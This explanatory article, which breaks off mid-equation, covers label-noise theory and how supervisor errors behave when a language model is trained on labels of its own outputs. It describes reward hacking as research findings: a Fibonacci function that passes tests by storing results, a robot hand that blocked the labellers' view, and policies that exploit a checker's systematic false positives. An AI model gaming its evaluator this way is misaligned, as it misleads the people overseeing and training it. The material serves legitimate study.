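# Labels on a model's own outputs compared with fixed noisy datasets

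## What is the difference between a fixed noisy dataset and labels on a model's own outputs?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples labelled by people or programs, and some of the labels are usually wrong. Researchers call these errors label noise, and a large body of theory describes how much of it a learner can tolerate. Most of that theory concerns a fixed noisy dataset, where the inputs are drawn and labelled once, with some mistakes, before training begins and without regard to the model that will learn from them.

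In much of the training of large language models, the model writes outputs, a person or a program labels them, and the labels change what the model writes next. A label error rate of 10% is harder to interpret here than for a fixed dataset, because it may have been measured on outputs that the model no longer writes.

### Photographs with wrong labels

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. To study real labelling mistakes, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had each of its 50,000 training images labelled by three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. All three gave the same label for about 60% of the images. A single worker's label was wrong 17% to 18% of the time, and taking a majority vote of the three cut that to 9%. They also made a deliberately bad set by choosing a wrong label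 wherever any worker gave one, and 40% of its labels were wrong.

Training comes afterwards. The classifier $f$ receives $N$ pairs $(x_n, \tilde y_n)$ of a photograph and a label, where the tilde marks that the label may be wrong, and an algorithm adjusts $f$ to make the average penalty for disagreement as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_n),\tilde y_n\big)$$

The algorithm may pass over the same photographs a hundred times. Each step changes the classifier $f$, but the photographs $x_n$ and their labels $\tilde y_n$ stay the same. If a worker labeled a truck "automobile", that label will pull the classifier towards "automobile" on similar pictures, but it will not add more trucks to the dataset or make the worker more likely to mislabel the next truck.

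Mistakes in a fixed dataset can still have plenty of structure. The workers who labelled pictures for Wei and colleagues confused trucks with automobiles far more often than with most other things, and their mistakes depended on the individual picture as well as on its class. Theorists tend to assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, an assumption that *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still describes as standard. Errors in a fixed dataset can be arbitrarily complex as long as they do not respond to the learner, so complexity does not distinguish them from errors in labels on a model's own outputs.

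### A model that writes what the supervisor labels

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output $y$. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on scores for the outputs it tries, researchers call this distribution the policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$. The supervisor is whoever or whatever labels the outputs, such as a person, another model or a set of software tests.

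When people provide the labels, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) described an early version for language models and tested it on tasks such as summarising articles.

1. The model writes four outputs for each prompt, for instance four summaries of one article.
2. A human labeller picks the best of the four.
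3. An algorithm fits a reward model, a second model that gives any output a numerical score, so that its scores predict the labellers' choices.
4. Another algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring outputs more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
5. The updated policy writes new outputs, and the reward model scores those.

In the version that Ziegler and colleagues call online, labellers also judge samples of the new outputs, and the researchers periodically refit the reward model to the enlarged set of labels. They use a reward model because human labels are scarce. The summarisation experiments used 60,000 human comparisons, but each policy went through two million outputs in training, more than people could feasibly be paid to read. By 2026, repeating the process had become routine. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from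 Human Feedback* that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training.

Most human labels in RLHF are pairwise preferences: the labeller sees two outputs and says which is better. (Ziegler and colleagues showed four at a time to save reading, and had found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores.) The usual way to turn preferences into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introduction for statisticians, write as

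$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that the higher-scoring output wins 73% of the time. Only differences in score matter, so a preference carries no information about whether either output is any good. As Lambert points out, both may be wrong. The labels are also noisy in the ordinary sense. On four-way choices between summaries, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their hired labellers 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

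The other common kind of label marks a single output as approved or rejected. People give such labels when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and programs give them in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check replaces the reward model. In one of Lambert's simple examples, the model must find the sum of the primes below 20. It writes out its working and an answer, and the checker extracts the answer and compares it with 77. In another, the model must write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the checker runs the code on three inputs with known results. A function that only returned those three results from a stored list would also pass.

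*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the update in which the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt and the checker gives each a 1 or a 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If the checker approves two answers out of eight, each approved answer gets about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of the approved answers and lowers that of the rejected ones, in proportion to these values. If one of the two approved answers is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the right one, and answers like it will tend to appear more often in the next group.

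Set beside the classifier's average above, the quantity that training tries to increase looks like this:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, which is fixed, and the outputs come from $\pi$, which training changes. The learner therefore produces the outputs it is trained on, whereas in the photograph case it appears only in the penalty $\ell$ and the data come from elsewhere. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) finds that methods built for noisy datasets rarely accommodate outputs that the model generates during training.

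Offline RLHF falls between the two cases. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes it from online RLHF, which gathers further preferences during training, whereas offline RLHF has only preferences collected beforehand. Those preferences are a fixed noisy dataset, and someone who only wanted to predict preferences on similar outputs could treat them as one. But the reward model trained on them is then used to score outputs that the policy generates later and that no person has judged. The training signal therefore still depends on the policy's own outputs, but through the reward model's scores rather than the human labels.

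### Counting a supervisor's mistakes

A supervisor giving approve/reject labels can make two kinds of error, approving an incorrect answer or rejecting a correct one. In an invented example, a supervisor labels 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct.

| | Supervisor approves | Supervisor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 320 | 400 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the supervisor approves, here 80 out of 400, or 20%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that the supervisor rejects, 60 out of 600, or 10%. Youden's J combines them:

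$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

which comes to 0.7. It equals the gap between the approval rate for correct answers (90%) and the approval rate for wrong ones (20%). A perfect supervisor has a J of 1. At 0 the supervisor approves right and wrong answers equally often, so its labels carry no information about correctness, and below 0 it approves wrong answers more often than right ones. Pairwise labels have no direct counterpart to the two rates. The nearest thing is the share of pairs in which the supervisor prefers the worse output.

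Real supervisors differ a lot, including in which mistakes they make. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, reports figures for two supervisors on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A checker that compares answers using fixed rules approved no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model doing the same job approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.50.

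Both rates are conditional on whether the answer is correct, so the share of approved answers that are wrong also depends on how often the policy is correct. In the invented example, 80 of the 620 approved answers are wrong, about 13%. If the policy improves until 900 answers in 1,000 are correct and both rates stay the same, the supervisor approves 810 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. Only 2.4% of approved answers are then wrong, even though the supervisor is no better. This assumes that the 100 remaining wrong answers are as easy to catch as the original 400 were, which the definitions don't guarantee. Rad and colleagues note that both rates can change over time, but nearly all the rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey come from fixed sets of outputs.

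### What comes to depend on the learner

A fixed dataset settles three things before training starts, and in the language-model procedure all three can depend on the policy.

One difference is which outputs get labels. When the labels are on a model's own outputs, a policy that has started writing long answers gets labels on long answers. Without new labels, as Ziegler and colleagues noted in 2019, a reward model trained on the original model's outputs has to score the outputs of a policy that may have become very different.

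The supervisor's error rate on the policy's outputs can also change during training, even if the supervisor applies the same standards throughout, because the policy starts to write answers that are harder or easier to judge.

When a supervisor labels a policy's own outputs, some possible outputs never get a label. The supervisor will almost never see an answer that the policy almost never writes, and if the policy avoids that answer because of an earlier error, no later label will correct the error. In CIFAR-10, every image had three labels, whatever any classifier predicted for it.

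Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe a feedback loop in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model shapes the policy, and the policy determines the data for the next reward model. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the data, and features that it underrates disappear. Suppose a reward model gives a little too much credit for a confident tone. The policy's answers become more confident, so labellers see mostly confident answers in the next round. After a few rounds, they have no hesitant answers left to prefer, even where hesitation was right. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that such errors accumulate, and that feedback has trouble correcting them once the policy has stopped producing varied alternatives. In their view, fitting the reward model to older data doesn't solve the problem,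 because it is then likely to misjudge the new outputs.

They class the shift in the data as tractable, meaning better methods within RLHF could reasonably deal with it. They class two related problems as fundamental: people cannot evaluate difficult work well, and people can be misled, so a model can gain approval without deserving it.

That division helps show where the dependence does most harm. If the supervisor never made a mistake, the policy's choice of outputs would affect how fast it learned and which answers it discovered, but every label would still be true. The rule checker on MATH-500 comes close to this. Its only errors in that test were rejections of correct answers, so it never accepted a wrong answer that the policy could learn to reproduce. Problems arise when the supervisor sees only part of the work and has to judge by appearances. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment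 in which people used flat images of a three-dimensional scene to judge whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where the labellers could not tell whether it had actually grasped it.

Errors in long technical work can also get past the people checking it. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by one of its models in October 2026 and withdrew three of them for errors in less than a day. Whatever checking came before publication had missed those errors. In a training run, a label can't be withdrawn the next day, because the update has already made the approved output more probable.

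## What does classical noisy-label theory prove, and from which assumptions?

A learner can find the right rule from a fixed dataset even when 40% of the labels are wrong, if the mistakes are random and there are enough examples. Theorists have known this since 1988, and much of the later work varies the assumptions. The proofs are short, so it is fairly easy to see where each assumption is used.

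### One error rate for every label

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) uses the example of a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. Inspectors search every traveller and report whether they found contraband. The official has a list of candidate rules, one of which is right, and wants to be 98% sure of choosing a rule that judges at least 80% of travellers correctly. If the reports are accurate and there are enough of them, the official can choose any rule that fits them all. With 1,000 candidate rules, 55 reports are enough. But a single wrong report may eliminate the right rule, so this method can fail when reports contain errors.

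Now suppose that each report has the same probability $\eta$ of being the reverse of the truth, whoever the traveller is, and that $\eta$ is below one half. Angluin and Laird's solution is to pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest reports. Let $\text{err}(h)$ be the probability that rule $h$ misjudges a random traveller. A rule disagrees with a report when one of them is wrong and the other is right:

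$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr(h \text{ disagrees}) &= \Pr(h \text{ wrong, report right}) + \Pr(h \text{ right, report wrong})\\
&= (1-\eta)\,\text{err}(h) + \eta\,\big(1-\text{err}(h)\big)\\
&= \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\text{err}(h)
\end{aligned}$$

A rule with a higher true error therefore also disagrees with more reports, so the best rule still ranks first. Noise only narrows the gaps between rules. When $\eta$ is 0.4, a rule that misjudges 20% of travellers disagrees with 44% of the reports, while the right rule disagrees with 40%.

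To tell apart two rates that differ by $s$ takes on the order of $1/s^2$ examples, and here $s$ is $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error that the official will tolerate. With $N$ candidate rules and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the number of examples that suffices is

$$m \ge \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}$$

For the customs official, this is about 900 travellers if 10% of the reports are wrong and about 14,400 if 40% are. Laird's tighter bound grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The official doesn't need to know $\eta$ beforehand. The right rule disagrees with the reports at rate $\eta$, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of $\eta$.

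Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally infeasible, even for very simple kinds of rule. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter, describes a way to avoid this problem for learners that only need to estimate frequencies in the data. The method inverts the last line of the derivation. If something that depends on the label has frequency $q$ in the noisy data, its true frequency is $(q-\eta)/(1-2\eta)$.

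The second line of the derivation relies on two assumptions. It uses the same $\eta$ whether the rule is right or wrong about a traveller, which would be false if the travellers who fool the rule also tended to fool the inspectors. It also measures $\text{err}(h)$ over a single population, the travellers whom the inspectors searched. Angluin and Laird thought their model suited cases where a reliable mechanism picks the examples and a separate, unreliable one labels them. They contrasted this with sending examples down a faulty line that can garble the example as well as its label. The learner would then receive examples from a different population than the intended one, and any guarantee would apply to the wrong population.

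### A separate rate for each class

Supervisors rarely reject correct answers and approve wrong ones at the same rate. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues allowed for this in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) by giving each class its own flip rate. If the labels are approvals and rejections of answers, the flip rate for correct answers is the FNR and the flip rate for wrong answers is the FPR. These errors are random in that their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on other features of the answer, such as its length or tone.

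Their main device is a corrected loss, a penalty that is right on average although the labels are not. Write $\rho_{+1}$ and $\rho_{-1}$ for the two flip rates, $t$ for the prediction and $y$ for the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$. For any bounded penalty $\ell$, the corrected version is

$$\tilde\ell(t,y)=\frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y)-\rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1}}$$

The denominator is Youden's J, which has to be above zero.

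The invented supervisor from the previous section has an FNR of 10%, an FPR of 20% and a J of 0.7. If a classifier predicts that an answer is correct, the ordinary penalty is 1 if the label disagrees and 0 if it agrees. The corrected penalty is $-0.1/0.7 = -0.14$ if the supervisor approves the answer and $0.9/0.7 = 1.29$ if the supervisor rejects it. On average, the corrected penalty equals the penalty that a true label would give. If the answer is correct, the supervisor approves it 90% of the time, so the average is $0.9 \times (-0.14) + 0.1 \times 1.29 = 0$. If the answer is wrong, the supervisor approves it 20% of the time, so the average is $0.2 \times (-0.14) + 0.8 \times 1.29 = 1$.

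The correction makes individual penalties vary more, so the learner needs more data to average out the variation. Natarajan and colleagues proved a bound in which the part of the error due to limited data grows with $1/J$, so the number of labels needed grows roughly with $1/J^2$. When the two flip rates are equal, $J$ is $1-2\eta$, which is again Angluin and Laird's factor. Gupta and Joshi report a $J$ of about 0.50 for a language-model judge on MATH-500. If that judge's errors were random, the learner would need about four times as many labels from it as from a perfect supervisor.

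Without a correction, unequal error rates shift the classifier's threshold. Even an ideal classifier trained on the invented supervisor's labels would call an answer correct once it was 43% likely to be correct, because the supervisor approves wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones. Natarajan and colleagues showed that weighting approvals and rejections differently in training also fixes this. Here a mistake on an approved answer would have a weight of 0.45 and a mistake on a rejected one a weight of 0.55.

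All of this requires knowing the flip rates, or tuning them on held-out data, as Natarajan and colleagues did in their experiments. If the FPR is 40% but the correction assumes 20%, the average penalty for calling a wrong answer correct is 0.71 when it should be 1. Most of their results assume independent draws from one distribution, but similar bounds hold when an adversary chooses the examples one after another, as long as the labels still flip independently at the same rates. The correction can therefore still work when the inputs respond to the learner, but it can fail when the flip rates change with those inputs.

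Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to any number of classes. They put the flip rates in a transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ gets the label $j$. For the invented supervisor, with correct answers in the first row and approvals in the first column,

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

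Their backward correction multiplies the vector of penalties, one for each possible label, by $T^{-1}$. For two classes, this gives the same $-0.14$ and $1.29$ as before. The forward correction adjusts the prediction instead of the penalty. If the classifier gives an answer a 75% chance of being correct, the supervisor should approve it with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.725$, and training compares that probability with the label. The forward correction's guarantee is weaker because it covers only the best classifier, not the penalty of every classifier during training. But it needs no matrix inversion and did better in their experiments.

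Patrini and colleagues also showed how to estimate $T$ without any true labels. The method needs a "perfect example" of each class, an input that certainly belongs to it. If a network trained on the noisy labels predicts a 90% chance of approval for an answer that is certainly correct, then the first entry of $T$ is 0.9. This relies on the theory's assumption that the supervisor is as likely to approve the clearest correct answer as any other correct answer. They described their noise model as an approximation, and the estimate of $T$ was the main limitation in their experiments.

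### Losses that need no correction

Some penalties tolerate noise without anyone knowing the rates. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, proved a condition for this with two classes, and Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to $k$ classes. A loss is symmetric if, whatever the classifier predicts, its penalties over all possible labels add up to the same constant:

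$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(f(x),i)=C$$

Mean absolute error adds up the gaps between the predicted probabilities and the label, and its penalties across all possible labels have the same total whatever the classifier predicts. With two classes and a prediction of 90% for the first, the penalty is 0.2 if the label is the first class and 1.8 if it is the second. With a prediction of 50%, the penalty is 1 for either label, so the total is 2 in both cases. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for neural networks, gives penalties of 0.11 and 2.30 for the 90% prediction and 0.69 for either label at 50%. Its total is about 2.4 for the confident prediction and 1.4 for the unsure one.

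When the noise is uniform, so that every label is wrong with the same probability $\eta$ and all wrong classes are equally likely, a symmetric loss satisfies

$$R^{\eta}(f)=\frac{C\eta}{k-1}+\Big(1-\frac{\eta k}{k-1}\Big)R(f)$$

where $R(f)$ is the average penalty under true labels and $R^\eta(f)$ the average under noisy ones. This is the customs official's equation with more classes. The best classifier stays the best as long as $\eta$ is below $(k-1)/k$, which for ten classes means up to 90% wrong labels. The guarantee is about averages over the whole distribution, and *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly states it for the limit of infinite data.

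Cross-entropy works better than this comparison suggests. If a model is flexible enough to learn the exact probability of each noisy label, it will still rank the true class as most likely under uniform noise, whichever of the usual losses it trains with. Patrini and colleagues point out that the dramatic failures occur in simple models, typically linear ones, where even mild uniform noise can leave a classifier close to random guessing. For large networks, a robust loss or a correction helps mainly because data are limited.

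### Error rates that vary with the input

People mislabel hard examples more often than easy ones. Massart noise is the mildest version of this. With two classes, the error rate may vary across inputs but stays below a fixed bound that is less than one half. The true label is then the more likely label for every input, so a learner with unlimited data and no restriction on the rules it can learn would still learn to label every input correctly.

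A learner that has to choose from a limited set of rules may not pick the most accurate one. Suppose rule A misjudges 10% of all answers, all of a kind that the supervisor always labels correctly. Rule B misjudges a different 15%, and the supervisor mislabels 40% of those. Compared with a perfect rule, A disagrees with the labels on 10 percentage points more of the answers, and B on only $15 \times (1 - 2 \times 0.4) = 3$ points more, so B matches the labels better than A even though it makes more mistakes.

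Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry bounded the damage for symmetric losses when the rate varies by input but the errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. If some classifier has an average penalty of zero under true labels, the noise does no harm. Otherwise, if the best achievable penalty is $r$ and the highest error rate at any input is $\eta_{\max}$, the learner's true penalty is at most

$$\frac{r}{1-\dfrac{k\,\eta_{\max}}{k-1}}$$

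With two classes and a highest error rate of 40%, that is five times the best achievable. The zero-penalty condition is strict, but in 2021 *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* reported no other known family of losses that had this tolerance without an estimate of how the error rate varies.

The share of wrong labels must be below one half at each input, not just on average. Angluin and Laird show this with two inputs that the true rule marks as positive. Input $a$ appears 10% of the time and has the wrong label in 60% of cases, while input $b$ appears 90% of the time and has the wrong label in 48%. The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of all labels, but a rule that marks only $b$ as positive disagrees with 47.2%. With more data, a learner that minimizes disagreements becomes more likely to choose the wrong rule.

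Malicious noise is worse still. In this model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, an adversary supplies a share $\eta$ of the examples and chooses both the inputs and the labels. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li that, for most kinds of rule, no algorithm can reach a true error of $\varepsilon$ if $\eta$ is as large as $\varepsilon$. Suppose two candidate rules disagree only about one kind of input, which makes up 10% of the population, and the adversary controls 10% of the sample. The right label for that kind of input then appears in 9% of the examples, and the adversary can supply the wrong one just as often, so no learner can tell from the data which rule is right. For a true error of 10%, a learner can tolerate almost 50% random errors but less than 10% malicious ones. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes a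 strategy that lets the learned rule give random answers. On one family of problems, this raises the limit to just under $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$, or about 17% for the same true error.

### The same assumptions in preference learning

Preferences fit the classical theory if the input is a pair of outputs and the label says which of the two is better. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, took this route with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy straight from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They assumed that every preference is reversed with the same known probability $\eta$. If $\mathcal L(y_w,y_l)$ is the usual DPO penalty when the label favours $y_w$ over $y_l$, their robust version is

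$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,\mathcal L(y_w,y_l)-\eta\,\mathcal L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\eta}$$

This is the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues with both noise rates equal, and it needs $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many preferences as training on clean labels would.

The experiment tested the robust version of DPO on a small model trained to complete film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, and 40% of the 10,000 preferences were reversed at random. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with the noisy ones, while the robust version reached 0.99 with the noisy ones. Training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning gave an average reward of 0.78 without the same correction and 0.94 with it.

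The pairs in this method come from the starting model, but the guarantee is about the trained policy's outputs. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore assume good coverage, meaning that the starting model's outputs vary in every feature the theory uses. If their tone never varied, for example, no number of preferences would show whether tone matters. Poor coverage and label noise each multiply the number of preferences needed. Chowdhury and colleagues also acknowledge that their method won't necessarily converge to the best policy, because the pairs do not come from it.

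Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied symmetric losses to the same problem in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, so they don't need to know the flip rate. They allow two rates, one for pairs where the first output is better and one for pairs where the second is. Swapping the two outputs in a pair also swaps the label, so they can reduce the two rates to a single average. For example, if the first output is better in 80% of pairs and the labels for those are always right, but half of the labels for the other pairs are wrong, the average rate is 10%. They prove that the learned reward puts outputs in the right order, which is enough for the policy to improve on its starting point. The proof assumes that every possible pair of outputs has some chance of appearing in the data.

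Both rates have to be below one half, and one of their examples shows why. An annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to an older model's is wrong about every pair in which the older model did better. If that is 20% of pairs, the average error rate is only 20%, but a reward model could fit these labels perfectly by learning to recognise GPT-4's style.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied how well a model can tell better outputs from worse ones after a limited number of training steps. They assume that examples with opposite preferences form two clusters in the model's internal representation, and that each label flips independently with the same probability. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the share of new examples from the same distribution that the model gets wrong stays close to zero until the flip rate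 is within a small margin of one half. That margin shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ with $N$ examples. The result does not cover the quality of the policy's own outputs.

The amount of noise in such experiments can be large. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had a fixed reference model write 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward. In the noisy version, they drew each label once from the Bradley–Terry model and kept it fixed throughout training, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Two answers whose scores differ by three points get the wrong label only about 5% of the time, so the errors fall mostly on pairs with similar scores, where the choice matters little.

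They found that the best achievable gain in true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, this formula explained 99% of the variation without noise and 95% with it. They measured the gain by using the trained reward model to choose among up to 8,192 answers per new prompt, also drawn from the reference model. They leave adaptively gathered preferences to future work.

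The first weak-to-strong experiments, which Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023, also used a fixed set of inputs. They tested whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. A small model learned a task from true labels and then labelled a separate set of examples. A larger model trained on those labels and often did better than its supervisor on fresh examples of the same task. The small model's mistakes were systematic, since they depended on the example, but what the larger model learned could not change which examples it trained on. This was also true when the task was to predict people's preferences between chat replies, because the larger model judged existing replies and did not write new ones.

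In most of these results, the learner is tested on inputs from the same source as its training data. The two results with guarantees about a policy's own outputs need an extra assumption about what the labelled pairs cover.

| Result | Inputs | Corruption | Where the learner is tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angluin and Laird: fewest disagreements | Independent draws from one distribution | One flip rate below 1/2 | Same distribution, true labels |
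| Natarajan and colleagues: corrected loss | Independent draws from one distribution | One known rate per class, adding up to less than 1 | Same distribution, true labels |
| Patrini and colleagues: transition matrix | One distribution, inputs unaltered | Known, invertible matrix of rates between classes | Same distribution, true labels |
| Ghosh and colleagues: symmetric loss, uniform noise | One distribution | One rate below $(k-1)/k$, spread evenly over wrong classes | Same distribution, true labels |
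| Ghosh and colleagues: symmetric loss, varying noise | One distribution, with a zero-penalty classifier for full tolerance | Rate varies by input but stays below $(k-1)/k$ | Same distribution, true labels |
| Malicious noise | An adversary picks a share $\eta$ | The adversary picks those labels too; $\eta$ must be below the tolerated error | Original distribution, true labels |
| Chowdhury and colleagues: robust DPO | Pairs from the starting model, with good coverage | One known flip rate below 1/2 | The trained policy's outputs |
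| Nishimori and colleagues: symmetric preference loss | Every pair of outputs can appear | Two rates, both below 1/2 | The trained policy's outputs |
| Im and Li: generalisation bound | Independent examples from two clusters | One flip rate below 1/2 | New examples from the same distribution |
| Aouad and colleagues: reward scaling | Pairs from a fixed reference model | Bradley–Terry labels, drawn once | The reference model's answers to new prompts |
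| Burns and colleagues: weak-to-strong experiments | A fixed set of examples | A small model's mistakes, made once | New examples of the same task |

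## How can the error rate change when the supervisor stays the same?

The classical results assume that a supervisor's error rates are fixed. When a policy generates the outputs, each error rate is an average over the policy's current outputs, so it can change when the policy does, even if the supervisor would still give each output the same label.

Let the acceptance function $a(y)$ be the probability that the supervisor approves output $y$ for a given prompt, and let $p$ be the share of the policy's outputs that are correct. Then

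$$\begin{aligned}
\text{error rate} &= (1-p)\,\text{FPR} + p\,\text{FNR}\\
\text{FPR} &= \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi(y\mid \text{wrong})\,a(y)\\
\text{FNR} &= \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y\mid \text{correct})\,\big(1-a(y)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

where $\pi(y \mid \text{wrong})$ is the probability of $y$ among the policy's wrong outputs. Training can change $p$. It can also change which wrong outputs and which correct outputs the policy writes. In some set-ups it even changes $a(y)$, because the labelling procedure itself uses the policy.

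A researcher can tell these causes apart by keeping a set of old outputs whose correctness is known and having the supervisor label them again later in training. If the approval rates on the old outputs have changed, $a(y)$ has changed. If they haven't, but the FPR on new outputs is higher, the policy is making different mistakes. If the FPR and the FNR are both unchanged, any change in the overall error rate must come from a change in the share of correct outputs.

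### More of the outputs become correct

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite MATH-500 error rates for a language-model judge and a rule checker. If a policy improves from 20% correct answers to 90% while each supervisor's FPR and FNR stay the same, the judge's overall error rate falls from 30% to 18%, because it errs more often on wrong answers than on correct ones. The rule checker's overall error rate rises from 2% to 9%, because it errs only on correct answers. Both supervisors distinguish correct answers from wrong ones as well as before, and each one's Youden's J is unchanged.

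The classical corrections still work after this kind of change. The corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues uses only the two conditional error rates, so it stays valid whatever the share of correct outputs.

### Random and systematic errors

The conditional rates themselves can change only if the errors are systematic. If the errors are random, $a(y)$ has one value for all wrong outputs and another for all correct ones. The averages in the formulas above are then the same whatever the policy outputs, so the FPR and FNR stay constant throughout training, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*.

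With systematic errors, $a(y)$ differs between outputs that are equally right or equally wrong. Suppose one supervisor approves each wrong answer with 10% probability, and another approves exactly those wrong answers that begin with "Certainly", which initially make up 10% of wrong answers. Both supervisors initially have an FPR of 10%. The policy cannot raise the first supervisor's FPR, but it can raise the second's to 100% by starting every answer with "Certainly". Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

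Whether a supervisor's errors are random or systematic has little to do with how erratic it looks. A checker that runs the same code on every output and always returns the same verdict for a given output has no randomness, so all its errors are systematic.

### How fast the false positive rate rises

A standard model of training makes this precise. Suppose that training maximises the approval rate minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

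$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[a(y)\big]-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. A larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty and therefore more pressure towards approval. As Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the best policy is the starting policy tilted exponentially towards the reward:

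$$\pi_\lambda(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda a(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, substitute $\pi_\lambda$ into the objective, which becomes $\frac{1}{\lambda}\big(\log Z(\lambda)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)\big)$. Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$.

Now raise $\lambda$ slightly. The logarithm of an output's probability changes at the rate $a(y)-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[a]$, so outputs with above-average approval gain and the rest lose. For any fixed quantity $f(y)$, it follows that

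$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f]=\sum_y \pi_\lambda(y)\,f(y)\big(a(y)-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[a]\big)=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(f,a)$$

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses the same identity to show that a proxy reward can rise while the true reward stalls or falls. This happens whenever the covariance between the true reward and the score that drives the tilt is zero or negative.

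The wrong outputs, taken alone, follow the same tilted form, since leaving out the correct ones only changes the constant. The FPR is the average of $a(y)$ over the wrong outputs, and the covariance of $a$ with itself is its variance. The same argument applies to correct outputs, whose average approval is $1-\text{FNR}$. For accuracy, $f$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. This gives

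$$\begin{aligned}
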